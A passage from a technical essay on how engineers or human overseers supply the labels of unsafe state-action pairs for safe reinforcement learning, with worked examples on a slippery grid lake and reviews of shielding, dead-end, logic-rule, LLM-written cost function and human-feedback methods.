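A sixth round deletes nothing. Apart from the goal, only tiles 0 to 3 remain, and the only action permitted on them is up, which moves the player into the edge of the map. The player therefore stays in place or slips sideways along the top row. The propagated labels mark 40 of the 44 pairs as unsafe. An agent that avoids those pairs never falls, but it can't leave the top row.

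Tile 4 shows how remote a marked danger can be. The player can fall within five moves only by slipping from tile 4 to 8, 9, 10 and 6, and then into a hole. If the player chooses left on tile 6 and the last unmarked action at each earlier point, each of these moves has a probability of 1/3. The whole sequence then has a probability of 1/243, which is above zero, so the algorithm deletes tile 4.

Stopping the algorithm early gives labels with a limited lookahead. The shield designed by Brorholt and colleagues computes how likely the agent is to stay safe for the next h steps if it acts as safely as possible. If no risk is tolerated, a horizon of one step gives the original 25 marks on the lake. Horizons of two, three, four and five steps give 29, 33, 35 and 37 marks, and six or more steps give 40.

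These results depend on the transition graph, which the one-step labels don't contain. Suppose the action left on tile 10 could no longer slip upwards to tile 6, and led only to tile 9 or tile 14. The one-step labels would be the same, because tile 6 is not a hole. But tile 10 would now remain after the second round, and so would every other tile except 6. The agent could then reach the goal with probability 1 and no risk of falling. So one of the 704 transitions that the designer has to rule in or out determines whether a safe crossing exists.

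Like the one-step labels, the propagated labels stay sound if the designer uses supersets of the true successor sets, but they can produce many more false alarms. Assuming that any move can lead to any neighbouring tile added only seven false alarms to the one-step labels. Under the same assumption, the algorithm deletes the eight tiles beside a hole in the first round and the remaining three in the second, so it marks all 44 pairs.

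### The risk of the best policy

The policy that maximises the chance of reaching the goal is quite different. It chooses up on tiles 1, 2, 3 and 8, left on tiles 0, 4 and 10, down on tiles 9 and 14, and right on tile 13. These actions all have the one-step label 0. On tile 6 the policy has to take a marked action, either left or right, which are equally good.

Let Vᵢ be the probability of reaching the goal from tile i under this policy, with no limit on the number of steps. From tiles 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 8, the player can only wander among those tiles until it reaches tile 9. All seven tiles therefore have the same probability, v. If the player chooses left on tile 6, the other probabilities satisfy

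- V₁₄ = (V₁₃ + V₁₄ + 1)/3
- V₁₃ = (v + V₁₃ + V₁₄)/3
- V₁₀ = (v + V₆ + V₁₄)/3
- V₆ = (v + V₁₀ + 0)/3
- v = (v + V₁₀ + V₁₃)/3.

The 1 in the equation for tile 14 stands for the goal, and the 0 in the equation for tile 6 stands for the hole. *Dynamic Programming*, a section of an online textbook, gives the same equation for tile 14 with a discount factor. It also explains that these values can't be calculated one at a time, because a slip can bring the player back to an earlier tile, which makes the unknowns depend on one another.

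The equations for tiles 13 and 14 give V₁₃ = (1 + 2v)/3 and V₁₄ = (2 + v)/3. Substituting V₁₄ into the equations for tiles 10 and 6 gives V₁₀ = (2 + 5v)/8. The last equation then becomes

2v = (1 + 2v)/3 + (2 + 5v)/8,

which simplifies to 17v = 14. The player reaches the goal with probability 14/17, or about 82%, and falls with probability 3/17, or about 18%. Every fall happens from tile 6, since the policy takes unmarked actions everywhere else. Gymnasium's default limit of 100 steps lowers the chance of success, because some episodes run out of time.

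No policy can be as successful as this one and as safe as one that follows the propagated labels. The only ways out of the top row lead to tile 4 or tile 6, and once there, every policy has some chance of a fall.

### Possible harm and certain harm

Research on *dead ends* also concerns states from which it is too late to recover, but it usually defines them more strictly. Fatemi, Sharma and colleagues (2019), in *Dead-ends and Secure Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, describe a dead end as a state from which the agent will reach an undesired final state whatever it does, although this may take some time. They were mainly concerned with the speed of learning, because an agent that explores in the usual way can need a prohibitive number of training steps if the environment has many dead ends and distant rewards. They proposed limiting how often the agent explores actions that lead to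 dead ends.

In a later paper on hospital treatment, Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021), in *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, give a formal definition. A state is a dead end if a bad outcome follows with probability 1 under every possible course of action. A potentially unsafe state needs only a probability *above zero* under every course of action. In a deterministic environment the two definitions agree, and the car that can't stop in time satisfies both. On the slippery lake they are far apart:

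| Tile | Round in which the algorithm deletes it | Lowest possible risk of falling | Best chance of reaching the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3 | never | 0 | 14/17 |
| 4 | 5 | 1/28 | 14/17 |
| 8 | 4 | 2/28 | 14/17 |
| 9 | 3 | 3/28 | 14/17 |
| 10 | 2 | 5/28 | 13/17 |
| 6 | 1 | 11/28 | 9/17 |
| 13 | 4 | 2/28 | 15/17 |
| 14 | 5 | 1/28 | 16/17 |

The two probabilities in a row do not add up to 1 because they belong to different policies. A player who gets back to the top row minimises the risk of falling by staying there permanently.

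The algorithm deletes seven tiles, none of which is a dead end. It treats a 1/28 risk on tile 4 the same as an 11/28 risk on tile 6. It even deletes tile 14, which is next to the goal and offers the best odds on the lake. This result makes sense only for a designer who accepts no risk.

Fatemi and colleagues' rule for avoiding dead ends takes the size of the risk into account. It limits the probability with which a policy π may choose an action:

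π(a | s) ≤ 1 − (lowest possible probability of a bad outcome after taking a in s).

The lowest possible risk of moving left from tile 6 is 11/28, so the agent may choose that move up to 17/28 of the time, or about 61%. For moving up from the same tile, the lowest possible risk is 2/3, so the limit is 1/3. For moving right from tile 0, it is only 1/84, so the rule hardly restricts that move. The propagated labels mark all three actions.

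Calculating these limits requires the transition probabilities, or enough data to estimate the risk directly. Fatemi and colleagues estimated the risk from records of intensive-care patients with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. They estimated that 12% of the treatments given to terminally ill patients had reduced the chance of survival, in some cases as early as 24 hours before death. These estimates come from past records alone, because researchers could not try suspect treatments on patients to check them.

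*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (2023) uses dead ends to give a learning agent more freedom. Suppose an agent that enters a dead end always fails within H steps, and failing has a cost of 1, discounted by a factor γ for each step of delay. The discounted cost from a dead end is then at least γ^(H−1) whatever the agent does, while the best policy from a safe state reduces it to 0. With γ = 0.9 and H = 10, the minimum cost from a dead end is about 0.39, so a threshold between 0 and that value separates dead ends from safe states. The deleted tiles of the slippery lake are neither dead ends nor safe states, because the lowest achievable probability of failing from them is between 0 and 1.

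The method evaluates a state under the *safest* policy available there. Recovery RL, an earlier method, uses the agent's current task policy instead, so it can misclassify a safe state as a dead end just because that policy takes unsafe actions there. The deletion algorithm also avoids this error, since it deletes a state only when every action fails.

### Looking further ahead without the graph

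Engineers often know which states count as accidents but not which states make an accident unavoidable. Thomas and colleagues ask them to list only the accidents, because identifying these irrecoverable states would require knowing the dynamics. They instead assume that once the agent enters an irrecoverable state, an accident must follow within a horizon of H* steps. For a car, the time it takes to brake to a standstill gives a natural limit on H*.

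They then change the reward. After an accident, the agent stays in the unsafe state and receives −C at every step. In a deterministic environment, the best policy never enters an irrecoverable state from a safe one if

C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^(H*) − r_max,

where r_min and r_max are the smallest and largest rewards. The penalty has to grow with the horizon because the agent can collect rewards for up to H* steps before the accident, and discounting makes the later penalties count for less. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, C must exceed about 0.11 for a horizon of 10 steps and about 1.73 for a horizon of 100. A designer who underestimates the horizon may set C too low, and the agent may then find a crash worth the reward that comes before it.

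The agent still has to predict the consequences of its actions, so it learns a model of the dynamics. The safety theorem again relies on the superset condition, which requires the model to output a set of states that always contains the true next state. In practice, Thomas and colleagues trained several models and used their average prediction, because planning for the worst one made the agent too cautious to explore well. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the version they tested. In simulations of four walking or running robots, that version earned similar rewards to several methods that learn no model, with far fewer safety violations. It looked 10 steps ahead, which worked slightly better than 5. Looking much further ahead could make the predictions less accurate, because each one builds on the errors of the one before.

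Ascari and colleagues avoid learning a model of the dynamics. They start from logical rules that give the probability that an action is safe at the next step. Rules that covered several steps would have to describe how the environment changes, which would again require a model and make the calculations much slower. Instead, their agent chooses among *options*, which are short programs of several actions, such as "drive to the next intersection on the left". The safety of an option is the probability that all its steps are safe. The agent learns this probability by updating its estimate for the current state after each step, using the probability the rules give for that step and its existing estimate for the rest of the option.

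In a grid city with pedestrians and a military zone, an agent that learned these estimates in advance had almost no safety violations while it trained on its task. When it learned them during the task, it had 87% fewer violations than an agent with the same options and no safety mechanism, and 83% fewer than one trained with a cost limit. But the estimate for an option covers only what happens until the option ends. Driving to an intersection can be safe even if every route onward is dangerous, just as moving from tile 10 to tile 6 is safe for one step.

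## Can engineers write the labels as rules?

Labeling every pair by hand is practical for the small lake, which has 44 pairs, but for few real systems. Anisimov and colleagues expect an engineer to write a short rule instead, such as "if adjacent to a hole, moving toward it is unsafe", and let a program apply it to every pair. They have such rules in mind when they claim that engineers can often name forbidden pairs without knowing the dynamics.

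Engineers can usually specify what counts as harm. But to write a rule about which actions are unsafe, they also have to specify where those actions lead, and that is a statement about the dynamics, even if it is informal.

### From a sentence to a test

The rule takes two lines of code:

```
def unsafe(tile, action):
    return lake[next_tile(tile, action)] == "H"
```

`next_tile` gives the neighbouring tile in the chosen direction, or the same tile if the edge blocks the move. A program runs this test on all 44 pairs and marks 9 of them, which are exactly the right ones when the ice isn't slippery. The same two lines work on a lake of any size, and if a hole moves, the engineer only has to run the program again.

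On slippery ice, the code still marks the same 9 pairs and misses 16 of the 25 unsafe ones, because `next_tile` returns only the tile the player meant to reach.

An agent can obey the rule and still fall into a hole about 96% of the time, compared with about 18% for the best policy. Suppose it takes one of the shortest routes to the goal, through tiles 4, 8, 9, 13 and 14. It chooses down on tiles 0, 4, 9 and 10, right on tiles 8, 13 and 14, and left on tile 1 if it slips there. The rule permits all these moves. With the default slip, the same kind of equations as in the previous section give the agent a 5/16 chance of reaching the goal from tile 9, 1/8 from tile 8, 1/16 from tile 4 and 1/24 from the start.

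The repair is to replace the single next tile with a set:

```
def unsafe(tile, action):
    return any(lake[t] == "H" for t in outcomes(tile, action))
```

If `outcomes` returns the intended tile and the two sideways ones, the program produces the correct 25 marks. Written this way, the rule has two explicit parts, a test for harm and an assumption about successor sets. The English sentence has both parts too, but the second is only implied by the words "moving toward it". By the superset argument, the labels are sound as long as `outcomes` includes every possible successor.

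Anisimov and colleagues' safety proof takes the labelling function as given, so it cannot reveal a forgotten outcome. They also assume that every safety-critical state has a safe action. Checking this assumption correctly would expose the mistake on this map, because the assumption fails at tile 6. But an engineer who has forgotten about slipping will check it with the faulty rule, and it will appear to hold.

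### Stopping beside a pedestrian

A published experiment contains a similar gap. Ascari and colleagues write their safety rules in ProbLog, a programming language that combines logical rules with probabilities. Their program receives the chosen action and a sensor reading for each of the four neighbouring cells. Four facts define where the moves lead, such as left leading to the cell on the left. An action is unsafe if it leads to a cell that contains a pedestrian or is in a military zone. A separate rule classifies stopping as safe in every situation.

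These statements are true on the larger of their two maps. On the smaller map, where the agent sometimes repeats its previous action, the program is the same but omits the military zone. An agent that has just moved right up to a pedestrian and then chooses to stop still has a 30% chance of hitting them, but the program gives stopping a safety probability of 1. Ascari and colleagues say they assume the rules are correct.

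Fixing the rule precisely would require adding the previous action as an input, because the danger depends on it and the sensors don't report it. Without that input, a sound rule would have to mark every action as unsafe, including stopping, whenever a pedestrian is in a neighbouring cell.

On this map, an agent shielded with the one-step rules committed far more violations than one that judged whole options (the short programs of several actions described earlier). The option-level method reduced violations by 98% when the agent learned its safety estimates in advance, and by 75% when it learned them during the task. Ascari and colleagues credit the method's longer foresight. That surely explains part of the difference, but the missing outcome may also contribute, since an agent that keeps its distance from pedestrians rarely enters the cells where the rule is wrong. The comparison can't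 separate the two effects because none of the baselines used a corrected one-step rule.

### What the engineer writes down

There are several established ways to write this kind of knowledge, and they differ in how much they say about successor sets.

| What the engineer supplies | What it produces | What it leaves unmodelled |
|---|---|---|
| An action mask | a yes or no for each action in each state | where any action leads |
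| A coarse model of the safety-relevant dynamics, and a safety condition | the actions after which the agent can still stay safe | rewards, probabilities and everything irrelevant to safety |
| Logical rules with probabilities | the probability that each action is safe | usually later steps, and whatever the sensors miss |
| A description of the hazards in ordinary language | a program that labels states | where any action leads |

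An action mask is a list with one entry per action, which is 1 if the agent may take the action and 0 if it may not. On tile 1 without slipping, the mask for left, down, right and up is (1, 0, 1, 1). This is a row of the table U with the zeros and ones exchanged, so it needs no further computation. Some learning algorithms accept masks directly.

Masks suit prohibitions that don't depend on the dynamics, such as "never open this valve during maintenance". For other prohibitions, a mask records what is forbidden but not why. An engineer who inherits a mask that forbids left on tile 1 can't tell whether the reason is slippery ice or a typing error, and if the ice changes, someone has to reconsider every entry. Whoever writes the mask also still needs to know which actions are unsafe in which states. Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*,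 point out that work on shields that reject unsafe actions often assumes that a set of safe state-action pairs is available.

### Modelling only what matters for safety

An engineer can instead write a small model and let an algorithm derive the permitted actions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) brought this approach to reinforcement learning. It adapted the shield from earlier work on reactive systems, which respond continuously to inputs from their surroundings.

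Their running example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. The agent opens and closes an inflow valve, and it should learn to do so in a way that saves energy. Nobody knows exactly how the heater's consumption depends on the water level, so that part is left to learning. The engineer supplies two things:

- **A safety condition**, written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must always or eventually hold. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and after each change the valve must keep its new setting for at least three seconds, to limit wear.
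- **An abstraction**, meaning a coarse model of how the level can change. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out each second. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in while the valve is open, and none while it is closed.

The abstraction specifies a successor set for each action, given as a range of possible levels. It contains no probabilities and omits the heater.

The algorithm treats the problem as a game between the agent and an environment that can behave in any way the abstraction allows. It then finds the states from which the agent can always avoid a violation, using the same backward reasoning that produced the propagated labels. For the tank, the game has 602 states, and the resulting shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. An open valve must stay open for three seconds, during which up to 6 litres can flow in and possibly none flow out. From 93 litres the level reaches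 at most 99, but from 94 it could reach 100. At low levels, the shield keeps the valve open until the tank holds 4 litres, because up to 3 litres can drain before a newly closed valve may open again.

A one-step rule would permit opening the valve at 96 litres, because the level can't exceed 98 a second later. A mask based on the water level alone would also be inadequate, because whether the agent may close the valve depends on both the level and how long ago the agent opened it. The shield therefore tracks the time since the last change.

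Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield blocks an action only if, in some environment that fits the abstraction, a later violation would be possible whatever the agent did next. False alarms can therefore come only from an abstraction that allows behavior that the real system does not.

The guarantee in the other direction holds only if the real system stays within the behaviour that the abstraction allows. If it doesn't, the algorithm counts the run as a win for the agent, even if the tank overflows. Some such convention is unavoidable, because no shield can protect against every imaginable environment. But if the pump can actually deliver 3 litres a second, opening the valve at 93 litres could add 9 litres within three seconds and make the tank overflow, even though the shield allowed the action.

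Even so, this form has a clear advantage over a mask, because the assumption is written down ("between 1 and 2 litres per second") and a colleague who knows the pump can check it.

### Rules with probabilities

Yang and colleagues object that conventional shields treat every action as either safe or unsafe, even though real sensors are noisy and safety is a matter of degree. They instead use a ProbLog program that contains the agent's current action probabilities, the sensor readings with their uncertainty, and a set of safety rules. Ascari and colleagues' program follows the same design.

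In one example, a car's sensors put the probability of an obstacle ahead at 0.8, and a rule says that accelerating towards an obstacle causes a crash with probability 0.9. The probability that accelerating is safe is therefore

1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28.

The 0.8 reflects uncertainty about the present state, and the 0.9 reflects uncertainty about what the action will do in it. The 0.9 is a small piece of a transition model. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the program has to represent the dynamics relevant to safety, so when they say that their method doesn't need to know the underlying MDP, they mean the full MDP.

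One could recover U from such a program by marking every action whose safety probability is below 1. This would rarely be useful with a neural network as the sensor, because such a network hardly ever outputs a probability of exactly zero, so nearly every action would be marked, as with Gaussian noise. Yang and colleagues instead multiply the agent's probability of choosing each action by the probability that the action is safe, then rescale the results to add up to 1. Suppose that the car would otherwise accelerate or brake with probability 0.5 each, that accelerating is safe with probability 0.28, and that braking is certainly safe. The chance of accelerating falls to 0.14/0.64, or about 22%. *Think Smart, Act SMARL!* (2024) notes that a shield of this kind still occasionally allows unsafe actions.

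Enforcing rules that omit a relevant variable can increase safety violations. In the paper's simulated car race, driving onto the grass was a violation. The safety sensors reported where the grass was but not the car's speed or the road's friction, so the rules didn't account for inertia. Even with perfect sensors, a conventional shield that rejected every action the rules called unsafe led to 18% more violations than no shield. A variant that occasionally let any action through had 37.8% fewer violations than the unshielded agent, and the probabilistic method had about half as many. Yang and colleagues argue that when the sensors are insufficient, the agent must be able to act slightly unsafely in order to learn, which it can't do if it relies completely on the rules.

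The argument about sensor noise has weaker support. A conventional shield has to round each sensor reading to 0 or 1, and the paper describes this rounding as harmful. Across all the test environments, the probabilistic method had 24.5% fewer violations than the conventional shield when the sensors were noisy. But it had 25.7% fewer when the sensors were perfect and there was nothing to round, so most of the advantage must come from something else. One possible source is the training method, which adds a penalty for unsafe policies and learns from actions that a conventional shield would have rejected.

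Rules can look further than one step, at a price. Yang and colleagues tried this in a version of Pac-Man where the agent has to avoid moving ghosts:

| Steps ahead | Sensors needed | Size of the compiled program | Evaluation time | Violations (normalised) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 116 | 0.01 s | 0.82 |
| 2 | 12 | 1,073 | 0.08 s | 0.65 |
| 3 | 24 | 8,246 | 0.66 s | 0.57 |
| 4 | 40 | 373,676 | 27.39 s | no result |

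The number of sensors matches the number of cells within reach, which grows only moderately as the check looks further ahead. The compiled program grows much faster because it has to cover the combinations of moves and ghost positions. Looking two steps ahead removed about a fifth of the violations, so the extra step was worthwhile, but a four-step check takes 27 seconds, which is too slow to use during a game.

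### Describing the hazard in English

Some engineers would rather describe a hazard than program it. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proposes PROCO, a method in which a large language model writes the program. PROCO is designed for agents that learn only from recordings of careful behaviour, which contain few or no accidents from which to learn what to avoid.

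The engineer describes the safety constraint and explains what each number in the agent's observation means. The language model then writes a short Python function that returns 1 for an unsafe observation and 0 otherwise. The prompt includes an instruction to be "a little more conservative" than the description, so that the function also marks states close to a violation as unsafe.

A program then tests the function on two sets of recorded states. The function should mark all of the known unsafe states (at most 100) and between 10% and 30% of the safe ones. If it fails either test, the language model receives the result and tries again, up to ten times.

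In one task, a robot had to stay more than 0.3 metres from hazards and avoid touching pillars. The first function used thresholds of 0.3 metres for hazards and 0.45 metres for pillars, and marked only 2% of the safe states. The second used 0.6 and 0.75 metres and marked 40%. The third used 0.45 and 0.6 metres.

The share of safe states near a hazard depends on the data collection method as well as the hazard. If the recorded robot had kept well clear of everything, tuning to the same target of 10% to 30% would move the thresholds outwards for reasons unrelated to safety.

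A rule can also refer to a quantity that the observation doesn't contain. One walking robot has a simple speed limit of about 2.34, but the observation contains only the speed at the end of each step, and the robot may have been faster during the step. A function with a 5% safety margin caught 98 of the 100 known violations, and one with a 10% margin caught 99. The language model then raised the margin to 15%. The English description of the rule was correct, and only the examples of actual harm revealed the problem.

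The function labels *states*, so it supplies only the test for harm. PROCO predicts the successors with a model of the dynamics learned from the recorded data. It trains seven neural networks to predict the next state and keeps the best five. A simulated step gets a cost of 1 if any of the five predicts an unsafe next state. The five predictions serve as the superset Ŝ(s, a), and one of the paper's theorems requires the true next state to be among them. Xue and colleagues admit that this is rarely the case in practice, which is one reason for the wide safety margins. If the function marks states some way before the actual violation, the learned model has fewer steps to predict and so fewer chances to make an error.

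They tested PROCO on 17 simulated tasks, using data from which they had removed all the unsafe examples. They added it to three existing methods for learning from recordings:

| Method | Safe tasks alone | Safe tasks with PROCO | Average reward alone | Average reward with PROCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FISOR | 0 of 17 | 15 of 17 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| CAPS | 1 of 17 | 12 of 17 | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| LSPC | 2 of 17 | 8 of 17 | 0.38 | 0.19 |

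The improvement in safety is large, and so is the loss of reward, although the original methods got much of their reward by ignoring the hazards. The standard for calling a task safe is also lenient. It allows an average cost of up to 10 per episode, whereas an agent that followed sound labels with no tolerance for risk would have a cost of 0.

The ablation tests, in which the researchers removed one component at a time, are more relevant to whether a hazard description is enough. Safety became significantly worse without the learned dynamics model. With FISOR, the average cost per episode was 14.5 without any rounds of feedback and 6.0 after up to ten rounds. So the results don't show that a hazard description can replace knowledge of the dynamics, which PROCO needs and gets from data.

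### Generating the model from the environment's code

If the environment is itself a program, its code specifies where every action can lead. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) uses this in MiniGridSafe, an extension of a popular library of grid worlds. MiniGridSafe adds slippery tiles, actions that may repeat, and other characters that patrol the grid or chase the agent. A single command exports the complete transition model in PRISM, a language for describing probabilistic systems.

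A companion library, TempestPy, reads the model and computes the risk of every state-action pair. The risk is the probability of eventually reaching an unsafe state if the agent takes the action and then behaves as safely as possible. The user sets a threshold, which the library uses to turn the risks into an action mask. With a threshold of 0 and no limit on the number of steps, the mask corresponds to the propagated labels.

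The user still has to define harm, for example by saying that the agent must not enter lava. But nobody has to write rules about where actions lead, and the model can't leave out a slip or a repeated action that occurs in the environment. The model would not include a hand-written fact such as "stopping is always safe".

Pranger and Könighofer demonstrate the tools on two small grids. In the first, the agent crosses slippery tiles beside lava and slides in the direction of the slope with probability 0.1. With a risk threshold of either 0.01 or 0.001, the shielded agent earned high rewards early in training and rarely touched the lava. An unshielded agent eventually earned reasonable rewards but kept falling into the lava throughout training. In the second grid, an adversary patrols a fixed route. The model omits the route and allows the adversary to make the worst possible moves, which gives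 a superset of its real behaviour. With a threshold of 0, the shielded agent soon learned to reach the goal while avoiding the adversary, whereas the unshielded agent never learned to avoid it effectively.

These experiments are demonstrations, with five training runs per setting. The method has to list every state individually, which limits it to small environments. Outside MiniGridSafe, the user must write the PRISM model by hand, along with a function that translates the agent's observations into the model's states. Either can contain the kind of mistake that automatic generation avoids.

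A physical robot's environment has no source code. An engineer can generate a model from a simulator instead, but the labels are then sound only for the simulator. If the simulated floor has perfect grip and the real floor doesn't, the labels will miss the same kind of unsafe pairs that the two-line rule misses on slippery ice.

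## Can people supply the labels by judging actions?

To label by judgement, a person looks at a state and a proposed action and answers "safe" or "unsafe", without writing a rule or a model. This uses the same ability as a driving instructor who reaches for the brake after predicting a collision, but could hardly list the successor sets behind the prediction.

A person's answer gives the correct value of U(s, a) if they consider everything that might happen at the next step. They still need to know where the action can lead, but nobody else can check that knowledge because they don't write it down. Someone who forgets that the ice is slippery will approve of moving left from tile 1, and the label won't show why. Unlike a rule, each answer covers only one state-action pair, so an algorithm has to generalize from a limited number of answers to all the situations the agent may meet.

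### Blocking an agent's moves by hand

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) ran the founding experiment in *Trial without Error*. Two of the researchers acted as overseers, watching agents learn to play Atari games slowed down enough for a human to keep up. An overseer could block an action before it took effect, in which case a safe action replaced it and the agent received a penalty. The researchers stored every state-action pair with a label recording whether the overseer had blocked the action.

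After about four and a half hours, they trained a neural network on these labels to predict what the overseer would block. This network, the Blocker, then replaced the overseer for another 12 to 24 hours of training at full speed.

Nothing in an Atari game is really catastrophic, so the researchers declared one outcome in each game to be a catastrophe:

| Game | Declared catastrophe | Result with oversight |
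|---|---|---|
| Pong | the paddle goes close to the bottom of the screen | no catastrophes |
| Space Invaders | the agent shoots its own defensive barriers | no catastrophes |
| Road Runner | the agent loses a life on Level 1 | 0.0001 deaths per frame, down from 0.005 |

Without oversight, the agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. The Road Runner result is a 50-fold improvement, but the agent still died once every 10,000 frames.

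Penalties worked less well without blocking. A comparison agent kept receiving penalties after the human phase, but nothing blocked its actions, and it never stopped causing catastrophes. In Pong, it repeatedly lost what it had learned about how bad they were and had to cause more of them to relearn it.

The Pong Blocker also stopped every catastrophe when the researchers paired it with other agents, including one trained to seek out the forbidden zone. In Road Runner, the Blocker became less reliable as the agent's changing behaviour led to situations unlike those the overseer had labelled.

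Wrong labels caused part of the trouble. With an early Blocker, the agent in Road Runner died an average of 0.002 times per frame. The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the labels for the 20,000 frames of training data and retrained the network. The original labels had cut deaths by a factor of 2.5, and the corrections cut them by a further factor of 20.

### Choosing when to block

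The Blocker gives each pair a score between 0 and 1, and a higher score means the overseer would have been more likely to block it. The designer must choose the score at which blocking starts. Suppose four unsafe pairs score 0.97, 0.90, 0.60 and 0.08, while harmless pairs score up to 0.30. A threshold of 0.5 lets through the unsafe pair that scores 0.08. A threshold of 0.05 catches all four, but it also blocks every harmless action that scores above 0.05.

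Saunders and colleagues suggest starting with a very low threshold, which causes many false alarms, and raising it until the agent has enough freedom to learn the game. This is sensible, but it ties the threshold to the agent's progress and gives no guarantee about how many catastrophes get through.

In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025) have a person watch runs of a robot and stop each one when it becomes unsafe. The final states of the stopped runs serve as examples of danger, and an alarm sounds whenever the robot comes close enough to one of them. They choose the threshold for closeness to meet a stated miss rate.

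Conformal prediction, the statistical method in the title, determines how close is close enough. Suppose there are N examples and the robot reaches a new dangerous state. Rank all N + 1 states by the distance from each to its nearest neighbour among the others. If the new state comes from the same source as the old ones, it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. An alarm that covers the first

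k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉

places therefore misses at most a share ε of dangerous states on average. With 25 examples and ε = 0.1, k is 24, so the alarm covers 24 of the 26 places.

This method can't provide the zero tolerance that U requires. With 25 examples, any ε below 1/26 (about 3.8%) gives k = 26, and the alarm sounds in every state. More examples lower that limit but never bring it to zero. The guarantee also holds only while the robot keeps the policy that the person watched. An agent that is still learning keeps changing its policy, and the Road Runner Blocker got worse under that condition.

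### Danger that is visible at the last moment

Saunders and colleagues call a catastrophe *locally avoidable* if the agent can still prevent it by changing course just before it happens. In Pong, for example, a paddle about to enter the forbidden zone can move up instead. Losing a point is often not locally avoidable, because the decisive mistake may have come hundreds of frames earlier.

They used only locally avoidable catastrophes, so the overseer had to recognise imminent danger but didn't need any skill at the game. One-step labels are enough if every state outside the unsafe set has an unmarked action, and local avoidability is close to that condition. On the lake without slipping, every fall is locally avoidable. On the slippery lake, a fall from tile 6 isn't, and an overseer who waits until the player is on that tile can no longer rule it out.

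The clean results in Pong and Space Invaders are therefore weak evidence about how the method would handle hazards such as a fast car approaching a wall, where the overseer must recognise states from which harm is already unavoidable. Saunders and colleagues note that driving involves both kinds of catastrophe and expect their method to help more with the locally avoidable kind.

### The price in human hours

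Their estimate of the overseer's time is a product of three numbers:

C = t × ρ × N,

where t is the time a person needs per observation, ρ is the number of observations for each catastrophe the agent attempts, and N is the number of labelled catastrophes that the Blocker needs. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120, which gives about 4.4 hours.

The middle number, ρ, rose to around 100,000 once the Pong agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, because the agent then rarely did anything the overseer needed to block. If the agent had behaved that well from the start, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 0.8 × 100,000 × 120 = 9.6 million seconds. That is about 110 days of continuous work, or 330 eight-hour working days, even though the network only had to learn to recognise the bottom of the screen.

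Harder games require more human oversight. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player can fall off ledges in many different rooms, and Saunders and colleagues thought that an agent of the time might need 100 million frames to reach them all. They estimated that overseeing it would take a year or more. At the Pong rate of 0.8 seconds per frame, it would take about two and a half years. They concluded that their implementation would not scale to such games.

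One proposed remedy is to call the overseer only when the agent approaches a dangerous or unfamiliar region. But then an algorithm has to decide when to call, and it must never overlook a new kind of danger.

### Asking only where the answer is open

*Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Bennett, Misra and Kallus, 2022) solves that problem under strong assumptions. Its algorithm, SABRE, collects yes-or-no labels between episodes, so nobody has to watch in real time. It can request labels only for states the agent has visited, but the agent doesn't need to have tried the action. For example, a cleaning robot can stop at the top of a staircase, and its owner can say afterwards whether driving forward would have been safe.

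The designer starts with a set F of candidate safety functions, each of which classifies every state-action pair as safe or unsafe. Given a set D of labelled pairs, the candidates that agree with all the labels are

V(D) = {f ∈ F : f(s, a) = c for every labelled pair (s, a, c) in D}.

For each action a, the *region of disagreement* contains the states about which these remaining candidates differ:

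RD_a(D) = {s : f(s, a) ≠ f′(s, a) for some f and f′ in V(D)}.

The agent takes an action only if all the remaining candidates classify it as safe. If the true safety function belongs to F, correct labels never eliminate it, so it also classifies the action as safe. This is the superset argument again, applied to possible rules instead of possible outcomes.

Suppose the cleaning robot meets ramps of different slopes. Driving down a ramp is safe up to some slope between 0° and 40°, but the designer doesn't know this limit. The robot can always turn back. F contains one candidate for each possible limit.

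| Latest answer | Where the limit may lie | Slopes the robot drives down | Slopes that need a label |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0° to 40° | none | all |
| 10° is safe | 10° to 40° | up to 10° | above 10° |
| 30° is unsafe | 10° to 30° | up to 10° | between 10° and 30° |
| 18° is safe | 18° to 30° | up to 18° | between 18° and 30° |
| 22° is unsafe | 18° to 22° | up to 18° | between 18° and 22° |

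After four answers, ramps of 14° and 35° need no label. The robot still refuses a 20° ramp, which may be a false alarm.

The questions soon become rare. Suppose the slopes arrive at random from a fixed distribution and the owner answers after each ramp. The n-th ramp needs a label only if it is closer to the true limit than every earlier ramp on the same side. At most two of the first n ramps are the closest on their side, and each ramp is equally likely to be one of them, so the chance that the n-th ramp needs a label is at most 2/n. Summing these chances gives an average of at most 14 questions for the first 1,000 ramps and fewer than five more for the next 9,000.

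In this example, the agent meets ramps whatever it does. In most environments, though, the agent's choices determine what it sees, and an agent that pursues only its task may take a long time to reach the states that need labels. SABRE therefore trains the agent in stages. It first rewards the agent for reaching the region of disagreement, while allowing only policies already known to be safe. The person labels the uncertain pairs found there, which lets the agent use more policies. After enough rounds, the agent trains on its real task with the policies that the labels have shown to be safe.

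The guarantee rests on two main assumptions. F must contain the true safety function, and the designer must know one policy that is always safe, such as not moving. Bennett and colleagues also assume a learning algorithm that reliably finds near-optimal policies, and they limit the complexity of F and of the environment. Under these conditions, SABRE never takes an unsafe action. With high probability, the number of labels grows no faster than

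A · H² · log(1/ε) · log(1/δ) · d_Π · d_θ² · d_VC,

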